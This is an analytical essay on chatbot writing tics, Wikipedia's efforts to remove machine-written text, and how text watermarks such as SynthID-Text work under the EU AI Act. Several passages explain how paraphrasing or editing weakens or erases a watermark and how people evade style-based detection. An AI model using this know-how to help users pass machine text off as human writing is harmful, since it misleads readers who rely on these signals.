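OpenAI handled the em dash differently at first. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, Altman announced a "small-but-happy win": if users told ChatGPT in their custom instructions to avoid em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". As Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out, the default had not changed, and some users replied with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes. The formal apology that OpenAI had ChatGPT write for ruining the em dash also contained one.

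The default has changed since then. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5 did.

Anthropic publishes some of its style rules in its system prompts, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 1 September 2026) tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words "come off as disingenuous". It also tells Claude to make every word add something, and says that clichés typically don't. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes the rule about "genuinely" as an answer to a common complaint. These prompts apply only in Anthropic's own apps and don't change the model itself, so other companies that build on Claude still get any habits it learned in training.

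For those companies and other users, Anthropic's guide to prompting Fable 5.1 (online by 1 October 2026) includes a paragraph against "mannered prose", which the tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces. Anthropic defines mannered prose as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, such as "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". Anthropic objects that it "makes the reader work harder so the writer can perform". Metaphors are also imprecise, because they bring in connotations the writer did not choose.

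Training seems to be moving in the same direction. Druck had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 topics for mannered prose. Articles by Opus 5.5 scored 37% lower than those by Opus 5, but still about 1.6 times as high as human articles, compared with 1.2 times for Astra. A Claude model may be a poor judge of Claude's mannerisms, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, has more authority over Claude than any other document. Anthropic uses it in training and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. The constitution describes Claude's values and character, while rules about single words such as "genuinely" are in the system prompt.

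Banning a tic can also produce a new one. The system prompt for an earlier Claude model discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. *What We Can Learn From Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) partly blames this rule for Fable 5 and Opus 5 packing curt points into dense paragraphs, like lists without the bullets. Anthropic's newer prompt relaxes the rule and explains that formatting can make a friendly chat feel too formal. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now warns that a long instruction against formatting can make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs. So a developer who removes a tic also has to check what the model does instead.

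### Clear, suitable or human

These changes can serve three different goals, though people often describe them all as making chatbots sound human. The first is clear prose, which readers can understand without extra work. The second is suitable prose, which gives users what they asked for, including the right length, tone and format. The third is prose that passes for human, so that readers don't realize a machine wrote it.

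An exercise in *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* shows the difference between making writing clearer and making it pass as human. The task is to write a message of about 120 words telling a budgeting app's customers that the app will import bank statements automatically. In a sample sentence, the feature gives the customer's budget "a clearer runway". The tutorial changes this to "Automatic imports can save you time", which is clearer. If the company then added a line saying that AI wrote the message, customers would understand it just as well and it would still be the message the company asked for, but it would no longer pass as a human employee's writing.

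OpenAI similarly wants its assistant to be pleasant to talk to without inventing a human inner life. When a sad user asks how the assistant is, OpenAI rejects a reply that cosmic rays have been getting it down, because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects a stiff statement that a language model has no feelings, calling it "not natural or empathetic".

Training a model only to pass for human can make its prose worse, because it would reward deliberate mistakes like those some people now make to avoid suspicion. Druck's measurements also suggest that prose can be less mannered without its word choice being closer to a person's. GPT-6 Astra's word choice is further from human writing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Astra's prose is less mannered than that of Opus 5.5, whose word choice has been moving closer to people's.

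Some requests do include the third goal. Fortune describes a nerve surgeon, Vaikunthan Rajaratnam, who has been trying to get ChatGPT to sound like him. But a developer can let users ask for a particular person's style without making it the default for everyone.

Developers don't always distinguish between the goals either. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic describes its latest models as "less machine-like", which could mean that they are easier to read or that they imitate people better. The low em dash rates are also hard to interpret. A model that imitated people closely would use the dash about as often as they do, and Opus 5.5 and Astra use it far less. But avoiding it altogether is also the best way to fool a reader who distrusts every dash. A single change in training can serve all three goals, whichever one the developer intended.

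### People who hide their use of AI

Because of this overlap, removing the tics helps people who pass machine text off as their own, and developers can foresee this. When ChatGPT began to obey requests to avoid em dashes, Engadget warned that readers might have to look more closely to recognize AI text. Some of the demand for removal probably comes from people who want to hide their use of AI. heise online's *Sam Altman* notes that the dashes may have embarrassed chatbot texts' "supposed authors."

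Supporters of removal reply that users are responsible for being honest about how a text was written, and that a model's prose style is the wrong way to enforce this. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a lease already knows that a machine wrote the answer, so the tics only make the explanation worse. They also appear in the work of people who say they used AI. A careful cheat can edit the tics out or ask for a different style, so they mostly expose careless people and cast suspicion on some who never used a chatbot. A school or journal can instead require authors to disclose their use of AI and penalize those who conceal it, whatever their prose style.

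This reply is convincing where someone can enforce such a rule. A teacher can ask a student for drafts, and an editor can question an author. The reader of an anonymous product review has nobody to ask, and style may be the only evidence. Careless deception is also worth catching, since many people never change a chatbot's default settings. Even if the user alone is to blame for the lie, a developer who removes the tics makes the deception easier. Supporters of removal must therefore show that readers lose little useful evidence, or offer readers another way to identify machine text.

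## The case for keeping machine writing recognizable

No prominent writer seems to have argued that developers should keep tics such as "tapestry" or the stock contrast so that readers can recognize a chatbot's prose, but many people rely on the tics for that purpose. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, more than 200 volunteers have registered for the project that removes machine-written articles from the English Wikipedia, and they work from a list of chatbot habits. Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, argues that hidden watermarks will make little difference because AI text "has always effectively been watermarked" by its dashes, oppositions and punchy one-liners. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has experimented with watermarking AI text* also describes the "AI Vibe" as an existing watermark and offers five ways to avoid it.

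The case for preserving a model's stylistic tics comes mostly from how people use them, and partly from writers who want machines in general to be recognizable.

### A clue that anyone can use

A tic requires no extra work to add, because the model already produces it. Readers can notice it without a key, software or help from the developer. A label such as "written with AI" is lost when someone copies only the text below it, but a tic is part of the wording and remains when the text is copied or printed. It also appears in text posted by people who never meant to disclose that they used AI.

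The tics can also help readers spot the text that most needs checking. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer without editing the prose has probably not checked the facts either. If the developer removes the tics, the same unchecked answer will look as if someone had edited it, so readers will lose the warning even though any errors remain.

When machine writing becomes harder to recognize, the people harmed are often not the developer's customers. A user who asks for a product description gets cleaner copy, but its later readers lose a clue that a machine wrote it. A developer that listens only to its users will hear many complaints about em dashes and few from those readers.

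This argument depends on readers recognizing the habits reasonably well and on enough machine text reaching them unedited. Wikipedia is the best place to see it applied.

### Wikipedia's guide

A few Wikipedia editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup after noticing "unnatural writing" with clear signs of AI, one of the founders recalls in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. The project's members maintain Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which includes examples from real articles and drafts. The guide is advice, and the wider community of editors has not adopted it as policy.

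One of the main signs of machine writing is inflated importance. A 2024 edit described the founding of Catalonia's statistics office as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The volunteers' explanation is that models drift toward whatever is statistically common. Specific facts are rare in the training text and vague praise is frequent, so a model might replace "inventor of the first train-coupling device" with "a revolutionary titan of industry". Such a sentence is a problem for an encyclopedia, whoever wrote it, because it leaves out the fact.

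The guide also sorts overused words by period, which helps editors work out when a passage arrived.

| Period | Typical model | Some of the overused words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament, boasts |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting |
| Since mid-2026 | GPT-6 | clearer, dependable, quietly, steady |

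Wikipedia's volunteers now list heavy use of em dashes as a historical sign of machine writing, dated 2022 to September 2026. They add that the newest models avoid the dash so thoroughly that unvaried use of commas and periods has also become a sign. Part of that passage has a "citation needed" tag.

Several of the most common signs of machine writing on Wikipedia in October 2026 had little to do with prose style. Editors were finding Markdown on pages that use a different markup, and edit summaries (the short notes that accompany a change) that emphasized "sourced content" without describing it. Some drafts arrived with a notice that a reviewer had already rejected them, apparently because a chatbot had filled in the template wrongly. A developer could remove a model's stylistic tics without removing any of these signs, so Wikipedia would lose only some of its evidence.

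*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* describes how Wikipedia editors find and remove chatbot text. An editor searches for a phrase such as "stands as a testament", or for several suspicious words together, and then looks through the page history for the edit that added the passage. If the text dates from before 2023, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it, and the volunteers say they find such text "startlingly often". If the text is recent, the editor checks the references, removes any that don't exist along with the claims that depend on them, and rewrites or cuts what is left. Articles that aren't worth saving go through one of Wikipedia's deletion processes.

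Style alone doesn't justify Wikipedia's harsher measures against AI-generated text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that in August 2025 editors gave administrators the power to delete some AI-generated articles quickly. Administrators can use this power only on the basis of the most objective signs, which don't include a high score from a detector. On 20 March 2026 editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* describes exceptions for polishing text and for translations by people who know the language well enough to check them. Under the rule, editors shouldn't rely on writing style alone but should consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards and look at the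 contributor's editing history (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once editors have established that someone has a record of using AI, they may undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. The edits must match, in timing and pattern, others that very likely came from a model. A suspicious phrase can therefore prompt an investigation, but editors need other evidence to reach a conclusion. Anyone can restore the removed material by checking it against its sources and taking responsibility for it.

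The volunteers come closest to arguing for preservation when they ask their fellow editors not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because "that could just make detection harder". An editor who deletes the bold type and the word "pivotal" may leave an invented reference in place and remove the clue that would have led someone to it. An earlier version of the page, which beSpacific's *Wikipedia* reproduces, added that polished AI text may lack the surface defects but probably still has the deeper problems. The volunteers were not addressing developers, but a developer who trains these defects out of a model removes the same clues from every article written with it.

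They also warn against relying too much on style. Models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia, so every sign also occurs in human text. Perfect grammar, formal prose and the occasional "consequently" are poor evidence of machine writing. Even experienced chatbot users sometimes make false accusations, which drive away new editors.

Wikipedia's editors can also correct a wrong guess more easily than most readers, because the site keeps every version of every page and they can ask a contributor to explain a doubtful reference. Someone reading an anonymous review has only the style to go on, and so is more likely to misjudge an innocent writer.

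### Machines that sound like machines

A broader argument is that people should always be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply it to synthetic voices in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They argue that, unlike a person, who can be a friend, an AI is at best a tool and at worst a means of manipulation, and that its controller sets its agenda. They reject labels because machine speech comes in too many forms, and want a sign that listeners can recognize in any language within one second of audio.

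Schneier and Raghavan propose running synthetic speech through a ring modulator, which multiplies a voice by a steady low tone. The makers of *Doctor Who* used one at about 30 hertz for the Daleks in the 1960s, so audiences already associate the sound with robots. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a minimum strength of perhaps 20%. The effect takes little computation, works in real time and, they say, leaves the words intelligible. They don't expect scammers to comply, but they think most synthetic speech will come from major companies' services, which could adopt a standard.

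Several readers of the blog objected that the samples sounded like a bad phone line, others found them grating, and one with slightly impaired hearing could barely follow the strongest version.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more alarmed case in *The Atlantic* in 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He worried that whoever controlled them could exploit people's fears and anxieties until democratic consent meant little. Dennett wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people or passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money.

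Dennett would not have been satisfied with stylistic tics, though. He wanted something like the EURion Constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying machines can recognize, and he wanted phones and computers to carry software that would warn users about fakes. He thought that even if people taught one another reliable ways to expose counterfeits, the damage to trust would be enormous. Wikipedia's volunteers are now teaching one another to spot machine writing, which in Dennett's view is a poor substitute for a mark that doesn't depend on readers being suspicious.

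Some of this reasoning applies to prose. A reader of a persuasive message has the same interest in knowing whether a person wrote it, and a sign that needs no equipment is as useful on a page as on the phone. But a ring modulator changes only the sound of a voice, while a stylistic tic is part of the wording. A developer can make a voice buzz without making its explanation of a lease any worse, but filling that explanation with mannered metaphors would make it harder to follow.

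Prose tics are also less distinctive than a ring-modulated voice. Nobody speaks that way, so no human caller would be suspected of being a machine, whereas people do write "crucial" and use em dashes. Readers can seldom identify machine writing from one sentence, while a second of buzzing is enough to identify the voice. A tic in English may have no counterpart in Mandarin. Text often has mixed authorship too, and if someone drafts an email and a chatbot tidies it, it isn't clear that the result should sound like a machine.

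### Human-like tone

The worry about counterfeit people is partly about tone, and tone can vary separately from the tics. "I can imagine how uplifting that feels!" has no famous chatbot word in it, but it suggests a speaker with feelings. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built a measure of this quality. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said", and how probable it is after "It said":

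HumT(text) = log [ P(he or she said + text) / P(it said + text) ]

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it comes from people far more often than from objects, while computer code gets a negative score. The score uses only the first 300 characters, and it broadly matched the judgments of four human annotators.

Cheng and colleagues then scored more than 400,000 examples from five collections that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one for the same prompt. People chose the preferred answers in four collections, and an AI model chose them in the fifth, UltraFeedback. The preferred answers were less human-like on average in all five. The gap was largest in PRISM, which has many questions about values, but it was small even there. The average scores differed by about 0.04, so the preferred answers seemed about 4% less likely to come from a person (exp(0.04) ≈ 1.04). For greetings, the preferred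 replies were instead 3% more human-like, but this difference was not statistically significant.

To connect tone with harm, the team replaced "he said" and "it said" with other pairs of phrases, such as "my friend said" and "the stranger said". Human-like tone in model outputs correlated with social closeness (0.87), low status (0.80), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45). Earlier research had linked closeness and warmth to overreliance and emotional dependence, and feminine, subservient assistants to stereotypes. The team did not observe any of these harms. GPT-2 also computed all the scores from the same texts in much the same way, which may inflate the correlations.

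The team next trained a model to sound less human. They used DPO to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower score for human-like tone. The new model, DumT, scored lower for human-like tone and did better overall on a standard benchmark, though worse on the benchmark's chat portion. When annotators compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts, they preferred DumT for 40% and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who liked DumT found it less wordy and more informative. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things".

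This gives preservation only limited support. People tended to prefer answers that sound less like a person, but the study did not test whether anyone could recognize those answers as a machine's. Ordinary web pages scored lower than chatbot answers for human-like tone, so a model with a very impersonal tone could sound like a manual that a person wrote. A policy of removing tics would also cut much of what DumT left out, such as pleasantries and needless follow-up questions.

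### A designed machine register

Developers could make machine prose recognizable by designing a variety of language reserved for machines, instead of keeping the tics that training happens to produce. One reader of Schneier's blog suggested forbidding machines to call themselves "I", and another wanted every bot to begin by saying that it is a bot.

A model that dropped "I" would avoid falsely suggesting that it is a person, but this would not mark its text as machine-written, because people also write encyclopedias and instructions without "I". Plain prose would not mark it either. Good human writers share any quality that makes prose good, so a recognizable machine style also needs some arbitrary feature.

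Chatbots could mark their writing deliberately, for example by typing a double colon wherever people type a colon. Readers would learn this in a day, the prose would be no harder to follow, and hardly any human writers would come under suspicion. Unlike "delve", the marker could also stay the same from one release to the next. It would be much better than the accidental tics in these respects, but a single search-and-replace would remove it, and anyone could add it to a human text to discredit the author. The tics are harder to strip out because there are so many of them and most users couldn't name more than a few.

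A designed register would therefore keep much of the benefit when people post the default output, without the poor prose. It would do little against anyone who makes even a brief effort to hide the source. Developers would also have to agree to use it, because customers who want to pass the text off as their own could switch to a chatbot without the mark. Goedecke suspects that some of the anger at Anthropic's plan for a hidden watermark comes from such people, and a visible mark would bother them more. No major developer seems to have tried one in prose, so there is no evidence yet about how readers would react.

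### Edited and unedited text

People can also edit out the accidental tics. Tom's Guide advises users to write a rough draft themselves and have the chatbot refine it, and Wikipedia's AI cleanup guide notes that many sites now offer to "humanize" machine text to fool detectors. If the people most determined to deceive can avoid the tics this easily, honest users seem to get worse prose with no benefit.

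People publish a great deal of machine text without even skimming it. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing quotes a 2023 article on a mental health center that said it had no specific information "as of my last knowledge update in January 2022". A 2024 edit to another article included a chatbot's statement that it couldn't add content to Wikipedia directly but could help draft a bibliography. People who leave in sentences like these won't edit out subtler tics such as participle clauses. Newer models rarely produce such obvious signs, but Wikipedia's volunteers were still collecting examples of inflated significance and canned edit summaries in July 2026.

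Careless contributors are also a large part of the problem for an encyclopedia, since they are the ones who paste in references without opening them. How much catching them helps depends on what share of machine text people post unedited. Wikipedia's examples can't show that share, because the volunteers can't count the edited text they fail to notice.

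## The case for removing the tics and adding a watermark

With a watermark, developers could train out the tics and still leave evidence that a machine wrote the text. Supporters accept that readers need some way to tell where a text came from, but they think a hidden watermark can show this better than a flaw in the prose.

Anthropic now does something close to this. Claude Opus 5.5 uses far fewer em dashes than its predecessor, and its text carries a watermark. But Anthropic's stated reason for the watermark is European law, not the loss of the tics.

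### How SynthID-Text works

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of the same method.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a random draw then picks one. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might give "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. SynthID-Text leaves these probabilities alone and changes only the draw:

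1. The program draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities. The same word can come up more than once.
2. It combines a secret key with the last four tokens of the text, and uses the result to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties.
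4. The winners meet in further rounds, each with new scores, until one candidate is left. That becomes the next token.

Three rounds need eight candidates for every token, and 30 rounds would need about a billion. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, with a shortcut in the calculation that avoids drawing that many.

A single round with two candidates shows why the result still follows the model's probabilities. Both candidates are "overcast" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and both are "grey" 4% of the time. The other 32% of the time, there is one of each. On average, each word gets the higher score in half of these cases. The model therefore writes "overcast" 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

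The winner, however, is more likely to score 1 than 0. If both candidates are the same word, it scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. The chosen word therefore scores 1 with probability 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.58. Words written by a person without the key would score 1 half the time, and the watermark is the small excess of 1s over many words.

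The surplus shrinks when the model has little choice. If one word has a probability of 99%, the chosen word scores 1 with probability 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and so can't carry a mark. Dathathri and colleagues say that RLHF can make a model's choices more predictable. The training that produces many of the tics can therefore also make a watermark weaker.

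Adding a watermark doesn't remove tics, so developers have to remove them separately, in training. A model that overuses "tapestry" will use it just as often with this kind of watermark.

### Testing a text for the mark

A program with the key can test a text without the model. It recalculates each word's score and checks whether there are more ones than chance would produce.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that marked words score 1 with probability 0.6 and unmarked words with probability 0.5. In *n* words, unmarked text should have about *n*/2 ones, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. A text's *z*-score is therefore:

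*z* = (number of ones − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

A marked text with 400 free choices should have about 240 ones, compared with 200 for an unmarked text. The standard deviation is 10, so *z* is 4, which about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach by chance. With 50 free choices, the expected numbers are 30 and 25, and *z* is only about 1.4, which about one unmarked text in 13 would reach.

A school might set its threshold score so that it would flag fewer than 1% of unmarked texts. In this example, it would catch about 95% of marked texts with 400 free choices, but only about one in six of those with 50.

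Predictable words weaken the test because they score 1 half the time, whoever wrote them. If only 100 of the 400 words were free choices, a marked text would have about 210 ones and *z* would fall to 1. Real systems get more evidence from each word by using many rounds, although later rounds add less.

A watermark has a big advantage over style because the checker can choose its false positive rate in advance. If a university tested 100,000 human essays and required a *z*-score of 4, it would expect about three false alarms. People who write formally, or who learned English as a second language, would be no more likely than anyone else to set one off.

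This assumes that the writer hasn't copied marked text. In *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*, Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025) had unmarked models converse with watermarked ones. They used two older watermarking methods, including one that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. With Aaronson's method and a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked text, the test flagged 8.1% of one small unmarked model's replies, taken five at a time, compared with 0.5% when its partner was also unmarked. The small model was apparently reusing its partner's phrases. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, but a person who quotes a chatbot at length could cause the same error. Khachaturov and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds and scores that depend on longer runs of preceding words, though using longer runs makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

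### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. According to EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, systems are exempt to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

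The Act doesn't specify how to mark text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives the practical details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

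Signatories agree to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. They must offer a free detector, but may limit access to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators while text watermarks remain less reliable than other marks. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, so that readers don't have to try every company's detector in turn. They could build a shared detector or add a public signpost to each text that shows which company's detector to use.

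The Code also covers forensic detection, which tries to recognize a system's output after someone has stripped the mark. The drafters didn't consider this method mature enough to meet the law's requirements, so a developer can't comply just by pointing to its model's recognizable style.

The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. Many of them publish AI-generated material and don't develop AI systems. In the Commission's updated list, 95 organizations have signed the section on marking and 192 have signed the section on visible labels. Some have signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section on marking. Amazon and DeepSeek are not on the list.

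### What developers do now

Google began watermarking Gemini's text before the law required it. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* dates this to 2024. In October of that year, Google released SynthID-Text for other developers to use, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

Anthropic explained its own watermark on 14 August 2026. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe, and it says the mark contains nothing that could identify a user. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control the output's randomness.

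Anthropic offers its text detector only as a private preview, to groups such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, and to some companies that need to check their own output. Anyone can check the signed labels that Claude attaches to files such as images, but those labels are lost when text is copied.

OpenAI's plans for text were less clear when the law took effect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking mainly covered images and audio. Meta has a text watermarking method called TextSeal. Goedecke explains that it also changes only the source of the random choices.

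### Watermarks and tics compared

| | Watermark | Stylistic tics |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | People with access to the developer's detector | Any reader who knows the habits |
| Which models carry it | Only those whose developers add one, each with its own key | Most chatbots, but the habits change between models and versions |
| Short texts | Too few choices for a reliable test | One or two tics are weak evidence |
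| Factual text and code | Weak, because fewer words are free choices | Possible in factual prose and code comments, but rare in the code itself |
| Proofreading by the model | Often too few changes to detect | Mostly the writer's own style |
| Translation by the model | Present, because the model chooses every word | The model's habits in the new language |
| Rewriting by someone else | Weaker, and sometimes gone | Fewer, though another chatbot may add its own |

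A watermark gives better evidence than stylistic tics to an institution with access to the detector. A teacher checking a long essay can get a result with a known error rate, while "crucial" and a few participle clauses only justify asking the student about it. Someone reading an anonymous product review can't benefit from the watermark unless the website checks the text and shows the result. The Code encourages signatories to work with platforms on this but doesn't require it.

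Editing also affects the two kinds of evidence differently. Someone who deletes "tapestry" and a few em dashes removes the obvious tics but leaves most of the watermark. Paraphrasing damages the watermark much more. In SynthID-Text, each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one token disturbs five scores. In the simplified example, changing every tenth word would cut the *z*-score from 4 to 2, and changing every fifth word would erase the watermark. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but that replacing every word will. By the calculation above, a much less thorough rewrite could be enough, and another chatbot can do it in seconds.

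A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for detection, or it may come from a model without a watermark. Anthropic's detector also can't recognize text from ChatGPT or Gemini, because it has only Anthropic's key. Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarks are difficult to enforce on models that people can download and run themselves.

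Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns that if people come to treat the detector as the authoritative test, those who know how to avoid it will escape suspicion more easily than they do now. This risk is greater if developers also remove the tics, because a reader who finds no watermark in a suspicious text may still notice the chatbot's style today, but would have fewer signs to notice in plainer prose.

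### Marks on people's own writing

Some of the complaints in August came from people who use Claude for help with their own work. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argued that Anthropic was marking even grammar corrections, which the law exempts. A watermark built into the model applies whether the user asked for a whole draft or a punctuation fix.

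For light proofreading, this problem is mostly theoretical. When Claude returns someone's letter with a few corrections, the original determines nearly every word, so those words carry no watermark. If Claude freely chose 20 words in a 400-word letter, the expected *z*-score in the simplified example would be 0.2, far too low to notice.

The complaint is stronger when Claude chooses more of the words. Monash Lens gives the example of a non-native English speaker who asks Claude to put hard-won research findings into fluent English. Claude would choose most of the words, so the paper would carry the same watermark as a list of stale productivity tips that Claude wrote alone. Axios notes that communications teams could have the same problem with press releases that people wrote and Claude translated.

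Anthropic agrees that its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." The mark is accurate in both cases, since Claude helped produce the text, but a reader may take it as proof of cheating. Tics don't show how much a model contributed either. Schools and employers that use a detector would still need to decide which kinds of help they allow, and to ask the writer what happened.

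### The dispute over word choice

The fiercest objections in August were about the prose. Anthropic explained the watermark with the example of a model choosing between "overcast" and "grey", and wrote that the choice usually matters little to the reader. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* replied that these are different words and that a writer can have many reasons to prefer one.

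John Gruber argues in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* that watermarking is likely to make writing at least slightly worse, though he is open to proof that it doesn't. Developers normally allow some randomness because it improves the writing, but a watermark uses randomness for a different purpose. Gruber also points out that Anthropic applies less of the watermark to code, where the exact word matters, and argues that exactness matters in good prose too.

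Goedecke answers that a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20% will write "grey" a fifth of the time with or without a watermark, as the calculation above shows. In Goedecke's view, the critics imagine that the model would have written "overcast" if the watermark hadn't made it write "grey".

Gruber's comparison with code doesn't weaken this reply. Code carries less of the watermark because one next token is often far more likely than the rest, and prose also carries less wherever that happens. Where two words are about equally likely, a model without a watermark also chooses at random. A good writer might see a difference between the words that the model's probabilities don't reflect, but removing the watermark wouldn't correct those probabilities. The 404 Media author comes close to accepting this, deciding partway through the article that the real objection is to AI-generated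 text altogether.

Google also tested the watermark on users by sending a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and comparing the ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, both slightly in favour of the watermarked model and neither statistically significant. 404 Media objects that a thumbs-up is a poor measure of writing. This is a fair objection, because people may click it for a correct answer in dull prose. In a smaller experiment, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Neither test asked skilled readers to judge style, so the mathematical argument is stronger evidence that watermarking doesn't make a single answer worse.

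However, the guarantee holds only on average over all possible random scores, while a developer reuses the same key. The same preceding words therefore produce the same scores, so answers to one prompt can become more alike. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the setting they used somewhat reduces the variety between responses. A person reading one answer couldn't notice this, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants models to write less uniformly.

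SynthID-Text can also run in a stronger mode, with more than two candidates in each contest. This makes the mark easier to detect but changes the model's probabilities and lowers the quality of the text. Anthropic says that its version changes only the source of randomness and that it found no effect on quality in internal tests, but it gives no figures from them.

Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, gave a slightly different defence. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) summarizes a Euractiv report in which she said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that this is why the Code has a threshold of 200 tokens. With the milder mode of SynthID-Text, the watermark should be harder to detect in a short text, but the text should read no worse. Her concession about quality better fits methods that alter the model's probabilities.

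### Whether a watermark would change much

Goedecke also claims that style already marks AI text, so he doubts that watermarks will expose many more people. He argues that anyone suspicious enough to use Anthropic's detector could already have pasted the text into a style-based one such as Pangram, and that a watermark would therefore catch nobody who gets away with passing off AI text now.

Goedecke's argument depends on chatbots keeping their recognizable style. If developers train it out, readers will have fewer clues and the watermark will matter more. The argument is therefore a better objection to adding a watermark while keeping the tics than to replacing the tics with a watermark.

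He also notes that a watermark, like Pangram, gives only a probability, because a person could have chosen any of the marked words. But the error rate of a watermark test follows largely from how the key assigns scores, while the makers of a style-based detector like Pangram have to estimate its error rate from sample texts, which may not resemble the text in question.

Gruber expects people with something to lose, such as students, to use models without a watermark or run their text through a paraphrasing tool such as Declaude. That is probably true of determined cheats. Watermarks would mainly catch careless people, like those Wikipedia's volunteers deal with, and some who know to delete the well-known AI words but not to paraphrase the rest.

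Gruber would object to a hidden watermark even if it didn't harm the prose, because only the company with the key controls the test. "A useful watermark would be one that anyone can check," he writes. But developers have a reason to keep the key secret, since anyone with it could remove the mark or forge it in someone else's text. Even an open detector would help people evade it, because they could keep editing until the mark disappeared. The Code requires safeguards against this kind of misuse, but also says that restrictions on access to text detectors must be temporary.

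## Whether removing tics makes the writing better

Supporters of removal assume that removing the tics improves the prose. Counting tics can't test this, because it measures only how often a model uses dashes or stock contrasts. Readers have to compare the texts, preferably without knowing which ones a machine wrote.

### A blind test with 50 authors' styles

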